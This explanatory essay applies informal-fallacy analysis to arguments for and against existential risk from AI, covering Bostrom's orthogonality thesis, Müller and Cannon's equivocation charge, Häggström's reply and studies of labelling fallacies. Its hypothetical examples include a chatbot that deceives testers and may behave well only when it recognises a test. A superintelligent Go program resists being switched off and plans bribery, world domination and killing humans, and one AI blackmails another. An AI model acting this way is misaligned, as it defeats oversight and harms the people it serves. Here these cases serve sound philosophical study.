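# Informal fallacies in arguments for and against AI risk

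## What is an informal fallacy, and how can an argument be repaired?

An informal fallacy is a fault in an argument's content, wording or context rather than its logical form. Philosophers since Aristotle have collected and named faults in reasoning. Some of the names, such as straw man, false dilemma and hasty generalization, are now part of ordinary speech, where people mostly use them to dismiss an opponent's argument.

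Such accusations are common in the dispute over existential risk from artificial intelligence, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some AI researchers, company heads and philosophers think advanced AI poses this risk. Others think it does not, or that the question is too confused to answer. No catastrophe of this kind has happened, so nobody can settle the dispute by counting past cases. Both sides have to argue from analogies, the behaviour of present systems, and general claims about goals and power. These arguments easily go wrong, and anyone who already likes the conclusion will find the faults hard to see.

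### Faults of form and faults of content

In logic, an argument consists of a conclusion and the premises offered to support it. A formal fallacy is a fault in the argument's structure, and a reader can find it without knowing anything about the subject. In one example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, a speaker concludes that a woman is Brazilian because she speaks Portuguese and would speak it if she were Brazilian. The conclusion doesn't follow, since she might be from Lisbon. Any other argument with the same structure fails in the same way.

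Suppose someone argues that the keys are either in the kitchen or in the car, that they are not in the kitchen, and that they must therefore be in the car. The argument's structure is valid, but the argument is still bad if the keys could be in a coat pocket. This mistake is an informal fallacy, because studying the structure would not reveal it. We have to know where else keys might be.

Some patterns of reasoning are good or bad depending on the claims in them. In a slippery-slope argument, for example, a first step leads to a second, and so on to disaster. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three links, each with a probability of 80%. The first step then leads to the last only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). If each link had a probability of 99%, the first step would lead to the last 97% of the time, and the argument would be a good one.

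Speakers also differ in how much support they claim for a conclusion. In "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal", the premises guarantee the conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* also gives an argument that Socrates eats olives because he is Greek and most Greeks eat olives. Those premises only make the conclusion likely. Logicians call an argument valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false, and strong if that combination is possible but very unlikely.

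A strong argument can be better than a valid one. The logician Richard Epstein, in *Arguments and Explanations* (2001), imagines a man who wonders whether a neighbour's old birdcage would hold a parakeet. Every parakeet he has seen or heard of is under 60 cm tall, so the ones for sale at the mall presumably are too. He could make the argument valid by assuming that all parakeets are under 60 cm, but that premise is less plausible than the one he started with. Arguments about future AI face the same trade-off. If an argument concludes only that catastrophe is likely enough to plan for, objecting that it does not prove catastrophe does little to weaken it. An argument that doom is certain does require proof, which premises about the future can hardly provide.

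### Ten common faults

Philosophers disagree about how to define a fallacy, and some doubt that fallacies form a real category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* uses the working definition of an argument that "seems to be better than it really is", which is adequate for discussing ten faults that bear on the AI debate.

*Hasty generalization* means drawing a general claim from too few or unrepresentative cases. For example, a traveller meets two friendly people in Nicaragua and concludes that everyone there will be friendly. The number of cases needed depends on how much they vary; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a single electron is an adequate sample of electrons. A *weak analogy* applies a conclusion about one thing to another that differs from it in a relevant way. For example, someone might argue that a nation that gets new weapons will want to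 use them, just as a child who gets a new toy will want to play with it. The analogy is weak because play is harmless and needs no justification, while governments usually deliberate at length before they go to war.

A *false dilemma* treats two options as the only ones when others exist. "Will you give $20 to our environmental fund, or are you on the side of destruction?" leaves out the option of giving to a different fund. A *neglected alternative* is a possible explanation, outcome or action that the argument fails to rule out. For example, someone sees that a neighbour's car is gone and concludes that she is at work, when the car may be at the garage. Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole called this fault "imperfect enumeration" in their 1662 logic textbook.

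*Equivocation* is using one word in two senses so that the premises only seem to connect. An example is "The end of life is death, happiness is the end of life, and so death is happiness", where "end" means a stopping point in the first premise and a purpose in the second. *Motte-and-bailey* is defending a modest claim when challenged, then using a bolder one as if the same defence supported it. For example, a salesman promises that his tablets prevent colds, says only that "vitamins are good for you" when questioned, and then tells the next customer that the tablets prevent colds.

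The philosopher Nicholas Shackel took the name "motte-and-bailey" from a type of medieval castle, in which a grim stone tower (the motte) guards a pleasant but exposed piece of land (the bailey). In a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Shackel explains that a motte-and-bailey is strictly a doctrine, or body of claims, and that the fallacy occurs only when someone offers arguments for the modest claims as if they supported the bold ones. A speaker who retreats by admitting that the original claim was wrong and openly replacing it has committed no fallacy.

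An *argument from ignorance* treats the lack of proof for a claim as proof against it, or the reverse. Suppose a house buyer reasons that there is no dry rot in a house because nobody has ever found any. That is a good argument if a surveyor has lifted every floorboard, but worthless if nobody has looked. Such an argument is good only if people have searched thoroughly and a search would have found the thing if it were there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a version about the future, in which someone concludes that an invention is nothing to worry about because people have warned about it ever since it appeared and nothing much has gone wrong.

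*Begging the question* means resting a conclusion on a premise that is no more plausible than the conclusion. "Sam is honest; he told me so" won't persuade anyone who doubts Sam's honesty. Many such arguments are valid, which is one reason checking for validity is not enough to find every fallacy.

Someone sets up a *straw man* when they refute a position their opponent does not hold. For example, a resident asks for a lower speed limit outside the school, and a councillor replies that a ban on cars would ruin the town. Someone argues *ad hominem* when they reject a person's argument because of an irrelevant fact about that person. An example is the claim that Thompson's plan for the wetlands must be bad because police once arrested her for hunting without a licence. Facts about a person are sometimes relevant. If a developer proposes a shopping centre and stands to profit from it, it is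 reasonable to ask for an independent check of the figures, but it would be a fallacy to conclude from the profit alone that the figures are wrong.

### Writing out an argument and repairing it

People leave out what they take to be obvious. Epstein imagines a conversation in which Lee says it is stupid of Tom to want a dachshund, because Tom wants a dog that will chase a frisbee. The conclusion does not follow from Lee's words alone, but any listener fills in that dachshunds are low to the ground, slow and unable to jump. Claims that an argument needs but the speaker does not say are called unstated premises.

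A fair examination therefore starts by putting the argument in standard form, as numbered premises and a conclusion, and adding the unstated premises in the most charitable version that fits. One then names any fault and repairs it by making the smallest change to the premises or the conclusion that removes it. The last step is to ask whether the repaired argument still supports a significant conclusion. The verdict can be that the argument is sound as stated, sound in a weaker form, or beyond repair. "Sound" here means that plausible premises give good reason to accept the conclusion. Many textbooks reserve the word for valid arguments with true premises, a standard that the parakeet argument would fail.

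Interpreting an argument charitably often means choosing a weaker word. In *Reconstructing and Analyzing Arguments*, John Mack considers the inference that Tom has a college degree because he works for Merrill Lynch. The charitable missing premise is that most people who work there have degrees. "Everyone who works there has a degree" would also connect the premise to the conclusion, but a single counterexample would refute it.

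Charity needs limits too, or the reader will attribute claims to the speaker that the speaker never made. Epstein allows an added premise only if it makes the argument valid or strong, is plausible and would seem so to the speaker, and is more plausible than the conclusion. Cardiff University's *Argument Repair* (2019) points out that a reader cannot be sure what would seem plausible to the speaker without talking to them. For a published argument, the nearest substitute for that conversation is the author's other writing.

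People disagree about how generously to interpret an argument. Many textbooks advise readers to make it as rational as they can, as do people who recommend "steelmanning", or building the best possible version of an opponent's case. Trudy Govier's *A New Approach to Charity* supports a more moderate principle. But a character in Govier's dialogue *A Dialogic Exercise* fairly points out that someone who wants to know whether a conclusion is true has every reason to improve the argument for it. It seems right to be restrained when recording what the speaker argued and generous when repairing it, provided that nobody later credits the speaker with the improved version.

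Some arguments can't be repaired. Epstein gives up on an argument when, for instance, every obvious premise that would make it strong is false, or when its conclusion is clearly false. The second test works when everyone agrees that the conclusion is false. In the AI debate the truth of the conclusion is in dispute, so a critic who applied that test would be begging the question.

An everyday case shows the whole procedure. A friend advises: "Don't buy a car from Harlow's. My cousin and my boss both did, and both cars broke down within a year." In standard form:

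1. The cousin's car from Harlow's broke down within a year.
2. The boss's car from Harlow's broke down within a year.
3. (Unstated) If two cars from a dealer break down within a year, most of that dealer's cars are unreliable.
4. (Unstated) Nobody should buy from a dealer whose cars are mostly unreliable.
5. Therefore, nobody should buy a car from Harlow's.

Premise 3 is a hasty generalization. Suppose that one used car in ten breaks down in its first year, wherever people buy it, and that the friend knows twenty of Harlow's customers. Two breakdowns among them is then the number we would expect from an ordinary dealer. The argument also has a neglected alternative, which is that the cousin may never have checked the oil.

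A small repair replaces premise 3 with the claim that two breakdowns are some reason to suspect the dealer's cars, and premise 4 with the claim that a buyer who has some reason for suspicion should pay for an inspection. The friend's argument is then sound, but its conclusion is weaker: a buyer should have a mechanic look at any car from Harlow's before buying it. This conclusion is still useful because it changes what a sensible buyer does, and following it costs little. A repair that left only "some cars from Harlow's break down" would be useless, because that is true of every dealer.

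### Why a bad argument can have a true conclusion

Even if the cousin did neglect the oil, it does not follow that Harlow's sells good cars. Inferring that a conclusion is false because someone has argued for it badly is also a fallacy, called the argument from fallacy, but a formal one. It has the form "if the argument is good, its conclusion is true; the argument is not good; so the conclusion is false." Epstein gives a counterexample in which all authors of books on arguments are women, Epstein is such an author, and therefore Epstein is a human being. The first premise is absurd, but the conclusion is true.

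Exposing a fallacy removes the support the argument seemed to give its conclusion, leaving the listener with the other evidence. But if able people have searched for decades for a good argument and produced only bad ones, their failure is some evidence that no good one exists, because a thorough search would probably have found it. A single bad argument is not evidence of this. Anyone who alleges a fallacy has to show that the argument commits it, because naming one is easy.

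### The case for existential risk and the main replies

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts set out the best-known line of argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Condensed, it runs:

1. If people build AI systems with superhuman abilities, any given system is likely to be goal-directed: it will act so as to bring about particular outcomes.
2. The goals of such systems will probably differ from ours so badly that a world that fulfilled them would be worth little to us.
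3. Such systems would have the power to take control of the future, either rapidly or by gathering resources little by little.
4. Therefore, if people build such systems, the future will very likely be bad.

Each premise has reasons behind it. Customers will pay for a system that can work out how to reach a given objective. Nobody knows how to reliably give a powerful system one chosen goal and no other. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Greater intelligence also tends to bring greater power.

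Critics reply in several ways. Some say that systems of this kind are far off. This challenges the further premise that people will build such systems soon enough to worry about now, but not the conditional argument. Others say that people will be able to control these systems by correcting them, switching them off, or making them compete for users. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* makes the last suggestion by analogy with companies, which are more competent than any individual and do not overpower their customers. Still others deny that AI systems are, or need to be, of this kind. Grace describes a machine that reliably tidies a house by following a vast number of if-then rules, but doesn't tend to look for new ways to tidy houses. Grace presents such objections as gaps in the case that may well turn out to be fillable.

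The case depends on all three premises, so a critic needs a good reply to only one of them. But the premises don't have to be certain. If each has a probability of 80%, given the ones before it, all three hold about half the time, as in the slippery-slope calculation. If each probability is one in three, all three hold about 4% of the time. That is within the range of 0.4% to 5% that AI Impacts gives as an example of median estimates for human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI among AI researchers, forecasters and other relevant groups. The same page includes the objection that none of these groups has shown any skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

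## How could anyone tell which fallacies are most common?

Whether hasty generalization is more common than equivocation in the AI debate is a question about numbers. Someone who answers it from memory is making a hasty generalization from the bad arguments they remember, which will mostly be the other side's. A reliable answer would require counting the fallacies, which is harder than it sounds.

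### What a count would need

A researcher would first have to choose which sources to sample and fix a rule in advance for drawing arguments from them. The AI debate takes place in journal papers, newspaper columns, podcasts, blog posts and replies on social media, and the usual faults probably differ between them. The sample would have to include good arguments too, because 40 arguments with the same fault could be 40 out of 50 or 40 out of 5,000. The researcher would also have to decide how to count repeated arguments. If ten thousand people post the same false dilemma, it counts ten thousand times in a study of what readers come across, but once in a study of how many different arguments go wrong.

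The count would also need a coding scheme, meaning written rules for when to apply each label. Published lists range from Aristotle's 13 fallacies to more than 300, according to *MAFALDA*, a study of fallacy labelling (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023). The choice of list affects the ranking. If a scheme splits the straw man into five subtypes, each subtype will rank lower than the straw man would as a single category, even though the arguments are the same.

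*Two-Tier Fallacy Theory* (Hinton and Wagemans, 2025) attributes much of the trouble with identifying fallacies to a habit of describing and judging an argument in one step. In its procedure, a reader first identifies the type of argument in neutral terms and only then decides whether it is acceptable. For instance, a coder would record that a speaker argues from an analogy between AI and nuclear weapons, and would ask separately whether the analogy holds. When two coders disagree, they can then see whether they differ on the type of argument or on its acceptability.

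Finally, the coders have to agree. At least two people must label the same arguments independently, and the percentage of matching labels flatters them, because some labels match by luck. Researchers therefore often use a corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between coders, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two coders each call half of the arguments fallacious, and their verdicts match 75% of the time. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5. Coders of the AI debate should also hold different views about the risk, since two people who share a view can agree and both be wrong.

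Without a count of this kind, a ranking of fallacies is a judgement, however well read the person who makes it.

### How well people agree on labels

Computer scientists have built collections of labelled fallacies to train and test language models. Helwe and colleagues compiled figures from earlier projects on how well the annotators agreed with each other. Habernal and colleagues asked people only to spot ad hominem attacks in online discussions and got a kappa of 0.79, which is good. Sahai and colleagues had annotators look for one fallacy at a time in Reddit threads and got 0.515, with individual fallacies between 0.38 and 0.64. Goffredo and colleagues got 0.46 to 0.60 on a similar measure for American political debates. Martino and colleagues got the lowest figure, 0.26 on a different measure, when annotators had to find propaganda techniques in news articles and mark where each one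 began and ended. That figure rose to 0.60 after the annotators reconciled their differences.

Annotators in this work commonly reconcile their disagreements about how to label a passage. Jin and colleagues used this method for LOGIC, a 2022 collection of examples of 13 types of fallacy, drawn from online quizzes and climate news. Reconciliation gives every passage a single label, but it hides how much the annotators initially disagreed.

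Helwe and colleagues merged four existing collections, discarded the old labels and relabelled 200 of the texts themselves. They discussed each fallacious passage and gave it more than one label when they could defend each. Sixty-five passages received at least two labels. One was the argument that a candidate who won the last New Hampshire primary will also win the next. An annotator can say that the speaker has invented a causal link, or that the link is real (winning makes a candidate better known) but the speaker has ignored everything else that matters.

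The team then asked four other people to label 20 of the texts and scored their labels, along with those of several language models, against its own. The score, called F1, combines the share of a person's labels that were right with the share of the right labels that the person found. A perfect score is 1.

| Who labelled | Is there a fallacy? | Which of three broad groups? | Which fallacy? |
|---|---|---|---|
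| Four people (20 texts) | 0.749 | 0.352 | 0.186 |
| GPT-3.5 (200 texts) | 0.627 | 0.201 | 0.138 |
| Random labels | 0.435 | 0.061 | 0.010 |

When the researchers treated one participant's labels as the right answers and scored the others against them, the best score for identifying the exact fallacy was only 0.144. The test was small, and participants lost points for marking the wrong sentences as well as for choosing the wrong name. Still, they were much better at noticing that something was wrong than at naming the fallacy, which a ranking of fallacies requires.

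GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its score does not show what current models can do. But a better model would not be enough on its own to establish which fallacies are most common, because its score would measure how well it matches labels chosen by people, and people label the same argument differently.

Some of these differences come from what the annotators believe about the world. Helwe and colleagues give the example "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19!" One annotator may read this as a plausible warning, while another, who knows that the disease does not spread through contaminated surfaces, reads it as an appeal to fear. Annotators would disagree about "Stop building superintelligence or it will kill us" in the same way, depending on what they already think about AI.

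### The fallacy fork

Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) argue in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* that no definition, however sharp, can make the coders agree, because of a dilemma they call the fallacy fork. If we define a fallacy strictly, as a form of argument that is demonstrably bad, hardly anyone commits it outside textbooks. If we loosen the definition until it fits what people really say, it covers good arguments as well as bad ones, and the difference between them depends on facts that the definition leaves out.

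One of their examples is *post hoc ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this"), the fallacy of inferring that one event caused another because it came first. Almost nobody commits it under a strict definition, since even superstitious people don't think an event causes everything that follows it. A loose definition includes someone who eats a mushroom, feels sick a few hours later and blames the mushroom. It also includes someone who takes a homeopathic pill for a cold, feels better after three days and credits the pill. The two arguments have the same form, but only the first is sensible, because some mushrooms are poisonous, whereas colds pass without treatment and homeopathic pills are too dilute to do anything.

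The fork also applies to arguments about AI. Suppose a company finds that its chatbot sometimes deceives testers. It retrains the chatbot, repeats the tests, sees no deception and concludes that the retraining has removed the tendency to deceive. A critic calls this a post hoc fallacy.

On the strict definition, the company would have to believe that whatever comes before an improvement causes it. No engineer believes that, so the charge fails. On the loose definition, the company is arguing that the retraining probably worked, because it targeted deception and deception then disappeared. The charge fits this argument, even though the argument may be a good one.

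Whether the argument is good depends partly on the numbers. If the chatbot used to deceive testers in one conversation out of 100, and the second round had 50 conversations, a clean round would happen about 60% of the time even if the retraining had done nothing (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). If it used to deceive them in one conversation out of five, the chance of a clean round by luck would be about 1 in 70,000 (0.8⁵⁰ ≈ 0.000014). Even then, the argument neglects the possibility that the chatbot has learned to recognize tests and behaves well only during them. To decide whether to record a fallacy, a coder would need to know the test results and judge how likely that possibility is. People who disagree about AI risk may well disagree about that likelihood too.

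Choosing a definition is a serious problem for counting fallacies. Strict definitions give a count close to zero, while loose ones measure how often people use a type of argument, which is not a fault in itself. Helwe and colleagues, for example, call an argument a fallacy if its premises do not entail its conclusion. Taken literally, that definition would make nearly every argument about the future a fallacy.

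### Are the labels still useful?

In a later essay for the magazine Persuasion, *The Fallacy Fallacy*, Boudry describes asking critical thinking students to look for fallacies in newspaper articles and political debates. The students began to see fallacies everywhere, but most of their examples turned out not to be fallacies on closer inspection. Boudry tried the exercise too, usually found none, and eventually dropped it. Boudry concludes that fallacy labels are actively harmful because they give people a respectable-sounding excuse to dismiss arguments they dislike. In *Playing Fallacy "Gotcha!"*, Boudry (2018) recounts that readers of an earlier article on the fork wrote letters accusing it of a straw man, false alternatives, incomplete evidence and a false continuum.

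Several other critics suggested to Boudry that the straw man and begging the question are counterexamples to the fork, since both are easy to define and common in real life. Boudry (2017) answered that nobody can recognize a straw man by its form, because one has to check what the opponent actually said, and that false accusations of straw-manning are common. That seems right, but it damages the label less than Boudry suggests, because such checks are usually possible and often easy in a published debate.

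Aikin (2016), in *A (Modest) Defense of Fallacy Theory*, concedes that very few real arguments match the textbook forms, but thinks we need the names of fallacies anyway. Aikin compares them to moral terms such as "negligence", which is useful even though it covers many different acts and has no sharp boundary. Aikin treats a plausible charge of fallacy as an early step in a discussion, after which the accused speaker has to give more evidence or explain how the evidence supports the conclusion, and sometimes can't. Aikin also admits that students who learn only fallacies become "sharks, not arguers", who might spend Thanksgiving accusing their uncles of ad hominem instead of discussing anything with them.

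In *Are Logical Fallacies Useful?* (2017), the neurologist Steven Novella accepts that the fork exists but thinks most bad arguments fit neither prong, because they are qualified just enough to sound reasonable but are still plainly bad. One example is a UFO enthusiast who cannot identify a light in the sky and concludes that it is an alien spacecraft. Novella recommends using fallacy labels mainly to check one's own reasoning, since a motivated critic can make almost any argument look like a fallacy.

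*Don't worry, be gappy!* (Paglieri, 2016) reports a more technical objection from Godden and Zenker. They hold that an argument that fits a fallacious pattern looks acceptable only after the reader adds something the speaker left out, and that this gap is what makes the argument bad. Paglieri replies that ordinary arguments are full of such gaps and that listeners fill them easily. For example, a traveller who has heard nothing from the airline might conclude that tomorrow's flight will be on time, and a man who has heard nothing from his wife about a birthday present might conclude that he won't get one. Both are arguing from a lack of evidence, but anyone can tell that only the traveller has a good argument, because airlines announce delays and people keep presents secret.

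Aikin and Novella make a good case for using labels to start questioning an argument. In the chatbot example, "post hoc" is a useful reminder to ask what else could explain the clean test. But we can't count a labeled argument as a fallacy until we have finished questioning it.

Boudry and Novella also disagree about how often clear fallacies occur outside textbooks, and neither offers a count. Boudry relies on a classroom exercise, while Novella relies on long experience of arguing with believers in UFOs and alternative medicine, who are not a representative sample of people who argue.

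### The arguments on one podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) did much of the preparatory work needed to count fallacies, though they did not count them. They collected what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about the risks and effects of AI. The interviews typically last two to three hours, and the sample covers all but two of the first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026.

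The language models DeepSeek and Claude each summarized what a guest had said about AI, and a third model, GPT-4.1, checked both summaries against the transcript and wrote a final version. The three models then divided the work in the same way to break each summary into conclusions, premises and the links between them. They sorted the premises into five types (facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements) and marked each as stated or unstated. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk.

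To check the method, two doctoral students extracted the arguments from 30 of the summaries by hand and then reviewed what the models had extracted. In the first round, on output from November 2025, one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments, and they reported that the models had missed others. In the second round, on output from June 2026, both accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation and found no invented arguments. The students worked from the summaries, so their review did not test whether the summaries accurately reflected the interviews.

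For 76% of the conclusions, the supporting argument contained at least one unstated premise. Speakers stated more than 90% of their factual claims and forecasts, but they left unsaid 42.5% of their value judgements, 39.7% of their definitions and 32.3% of their causal claims. Leaving a premise unstated is not a fallacy, but anyone counting fallacies in these interviews would have to supply a missing premise in about three cases out of four, and whether they chose "most" or "all" for that premise would often determine whether they judged the argument fallacious.

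The models filled gaps in the arguments as if each speaker meant to be coherent. That is reasonable for mapping a debate, but it would hide some faults from anyone counting them, because the models may record an unstated premise where the speaker failed to notice a hole in the argument.

Pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises (5.85 on average) than optimistic ones (5.47) or neutral ones (5.33). The gap between pessimistic and neutral conclusions remained after the researchers controlled for topic, date and the speaker's profession and gender. They suggest that pessimists on this podcast may have felt they needed to argue at greater length. We can't judge from these averages who argued better, because extra premises strengthen an argument if each supports the conclusion separately but weaken it if the conclusion needs all of them to be true. Within a given topic, the two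 sides used much the same mix of premise types.

Of the 209 conclusions on existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs, and classified 82% of the pairs as impossible for one person to hold together. They then searched those pairs for root disagreements, which do not depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers. The table compares the types of root disagreement with the types of premise in the same arguments.

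| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definition | 4.0% | 5.5% |

One of the pairs is the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how superintelligence will develop. LeCun expects it to arrive gradually enough for engineers to add safeguards, while Yampolskiy expects systems that keep modifying themselves until nobody can guarantee anything about them. Four of their other disagreements, including one over which analogy suits AI safety, depend on this one.

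Definitions account for only 4% of the root disagreements, which suggests that, on this podcast, optimists and pessimists about existential risk are not mainly arguing about words. The figure doesn't show that equivocation is rare, because equivocation happens within one argument and the models were comparing the premises of different speakers. Definitions were also among the premises that speakers most often left unstated, which makes a clash between them easy to miss. In the podcast's arguments about AI companions, where people differ over what counts as a real relationship, definitions accounted for 10.4% of root disagreements, though the sample was much smaller.

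The students did not review this stage, so the percentages depend on the models' judgement. On existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both found the conflict in 74% of cases, and when their findings matched, they agreed on its type 85% of the time.

Koçak and colleagues state that they do not judge whether the premises are true or the reasoning sound, so they treat a careful argument and a crude false dilemma the same way. Their data also come from a single podcast, which is only part of the debate. One host interviews all the guests, many of them prominent scientists and entrepreneurs, and people talking for three hours probably make different mistakes from people writing papers or posting online.

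The 209 conclusions on existential risk would nonetheless make a good sample for a first count. Helwe and colleagues needed about 12 minutes per text. At that pace, a team drawn from both sides of the debate could label them all in about 42 hours and publish how often its members disagreed. The team would have to use the original transcripts, because the models' summaries leave out digressions and fragments of live conversation, and may therefore leave out some of the fallacies.

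## Does the orthogonality argument change the meaning of "intelligence"?

One premise of the case for existential risk is that superhuman AI systems will probably have goals that are bad for us. Many people find this hard to believe because they expect a machine cleverer than any human to see that, for instance, filling the world with paperclips would be pointless. The usual answer is the orthogonality thesis, and critics accuse the people who rely on it of the fallacies of equivocation and motte-and-bailey.

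### What the thesis claims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. The word "almost" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

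Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent can have plenty of this skill and still care about something absurd. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his own future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be an excellent planner.

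Bostrom uses the thesis to support a modest conclusion, that we "cannot blithely assume" a highly intelligent machine would be curious, kind, humble and uninterested in wealth. People tend to assume it would because they associate these traits with wise humans. The paper borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noticed that old science-fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and apparently didn't consider whether a giant bug would. An alien might at least care about food, injury or its offspring, because it would have evolved. An AI need not care about any of these, and its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on an island.

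In standard form, the argument is:

1. If high intelligence guaranteed good goals, a highly intelligent agent with bad or pointless goals would be impossible.
2. Such an agent is possible.
3. Therefore, high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

The argument is valid, and only premise 2 is controversial. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible. It does not imply that developers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they chose.

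### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine what happens when people use the thesis to argue for existential risk. They reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

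Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. People who predict a loss of control have in mind an agent that outdoes humans in nearly every domain. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence, and they take it to include the ability to reflect on one's goals, as humans do. The claim that intelligence can go with any goals is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill in reaching goals the agent already has. If the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, orthogonality would hold for only part of what a superintelligence can do.

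Müller and Cannon doubt that instrumental intelligence alone could be dangerous. Chess programs play better than any human and threaten nobody, because they have no information about the world beyond the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has described a chess computer that becomes dangerous after it works out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. But to work this out, the computer must consider its situation beyond the game, and Müller and Cannon regard this ability as a mark of general intelligence. They ask why a system with this ability would never consider whether chess matters.

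To illustrate the problem, they imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. They list 14 thoughts. Under the usual argument for AI risk, it seems the program could have four of these thoughts but not the other ten. The table paraphrases some of the 14.

| Thoughts the program can supposedly have | Thoughts it supposedly cannot have |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent. | It is more honourable to win by playing better than by bribery. |
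| I can't win if someone turns me off. | Some things matter more than my winning at Go. |
| Dominating the world would help me reach my goals. | Dominating the world might cause suffering and violate rights. |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances. | Killing all humans is bad, other things being equal. |

Müller and Cannon find this division arbitrary, because a program clever enough to think of robbing a bank should also be able to consider whether robbery is wrong.

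Müller and Cannon consider two repairs to the argument. One adds the assumption that no goal is better than any other, so a superintelligence reflecting on its goals would find no reason to change them. They reply that anyone who assumes this must admit that human extinction is bad only by their own standards, and could not discuss the matter with someone who welcomed it. They also say that nobody who makes the argument has stated or defended this assumption. Their claim that discussion would be impossible seems too strong, since people who doubt that there are objective moral truths argue about ethics all the time.

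The other repair is to suppose that an AI could see that its goal was wrong without being moved to change it. Müller and Cannon object that several philosophers, including Kant, have held that really knowing what is right brings some motivation to do it. They also ask whether a superintelligence could exist without motivation, and whether it would be dangerous if it did. They think this repair would also make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary.

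These objections are weaker. An AI that is unmoved by morality can still have other motivations, since the Go program would still be trying to win. The repair describes one way the orthogonality thesis could be true, so it doesn't replace the thesis. Bostrom had already suggested that even if moral beliefs can motivate an agent, a stronger desire might override them.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, but points out that it would need a standard for judging them. Suppose an AI that aims to make as many paperclips as possible considers changing its goal to preserving ecosystems. While it is deciding, its goal is still to make paperclips,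 so it will choose whichever goal leads to more of them, which will nearly always be the one it already has.

Häggström's exception is a kind of blackmail. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, it offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker accepts and rewrites its goal, but only because this leads to more paperclips.

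Häggström distinguishes the ability to consider a thought from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go program could consider everything in the right-hand column, because humans can, but it might reject some of those thoughts, as it would reject the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "likely to reduce the number of games I win", then killing all humans is not bad, other things being equal. If "bad" means "contrary to the Ten Commandments", the program could agree that killing everyone is bad and do it anyway, because it cares only about Go.

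Häggström admits that this reply fails if three disputed claims about morality are all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent will act on them once it has. An intelligent enough paperclip maker would then give up its goal, but people might still not be safe. If morality requires maximizing pleasure, for instance, a moral superintelligence might convert all matter, including us, into something that feels more pleasure than human brains can.

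Giving these claims some credence lowers the estimated risk but does not eliminate it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that all three are true, and that the chance of catastrophe is zero if they are and 10% otherwise. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 7% (0.7 × 0.1).

Häggström is right about the main point. Müller and Cannon have found a real ambiguity, but they also quote a definition that works in both premises. That definition, from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, describes intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A chess program has little of this ability because it can operate in only one environment. A system with a lot of it could work out that it needs electricity, money and human help without questioning its final goal.

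One of Müller and Cannon's own examples supports this reading. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who carries out orders, and general intelligence to a general who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But the general has only changed a subgoal, and she could be brilliant at her job without ever asking whether the war is worth winning.

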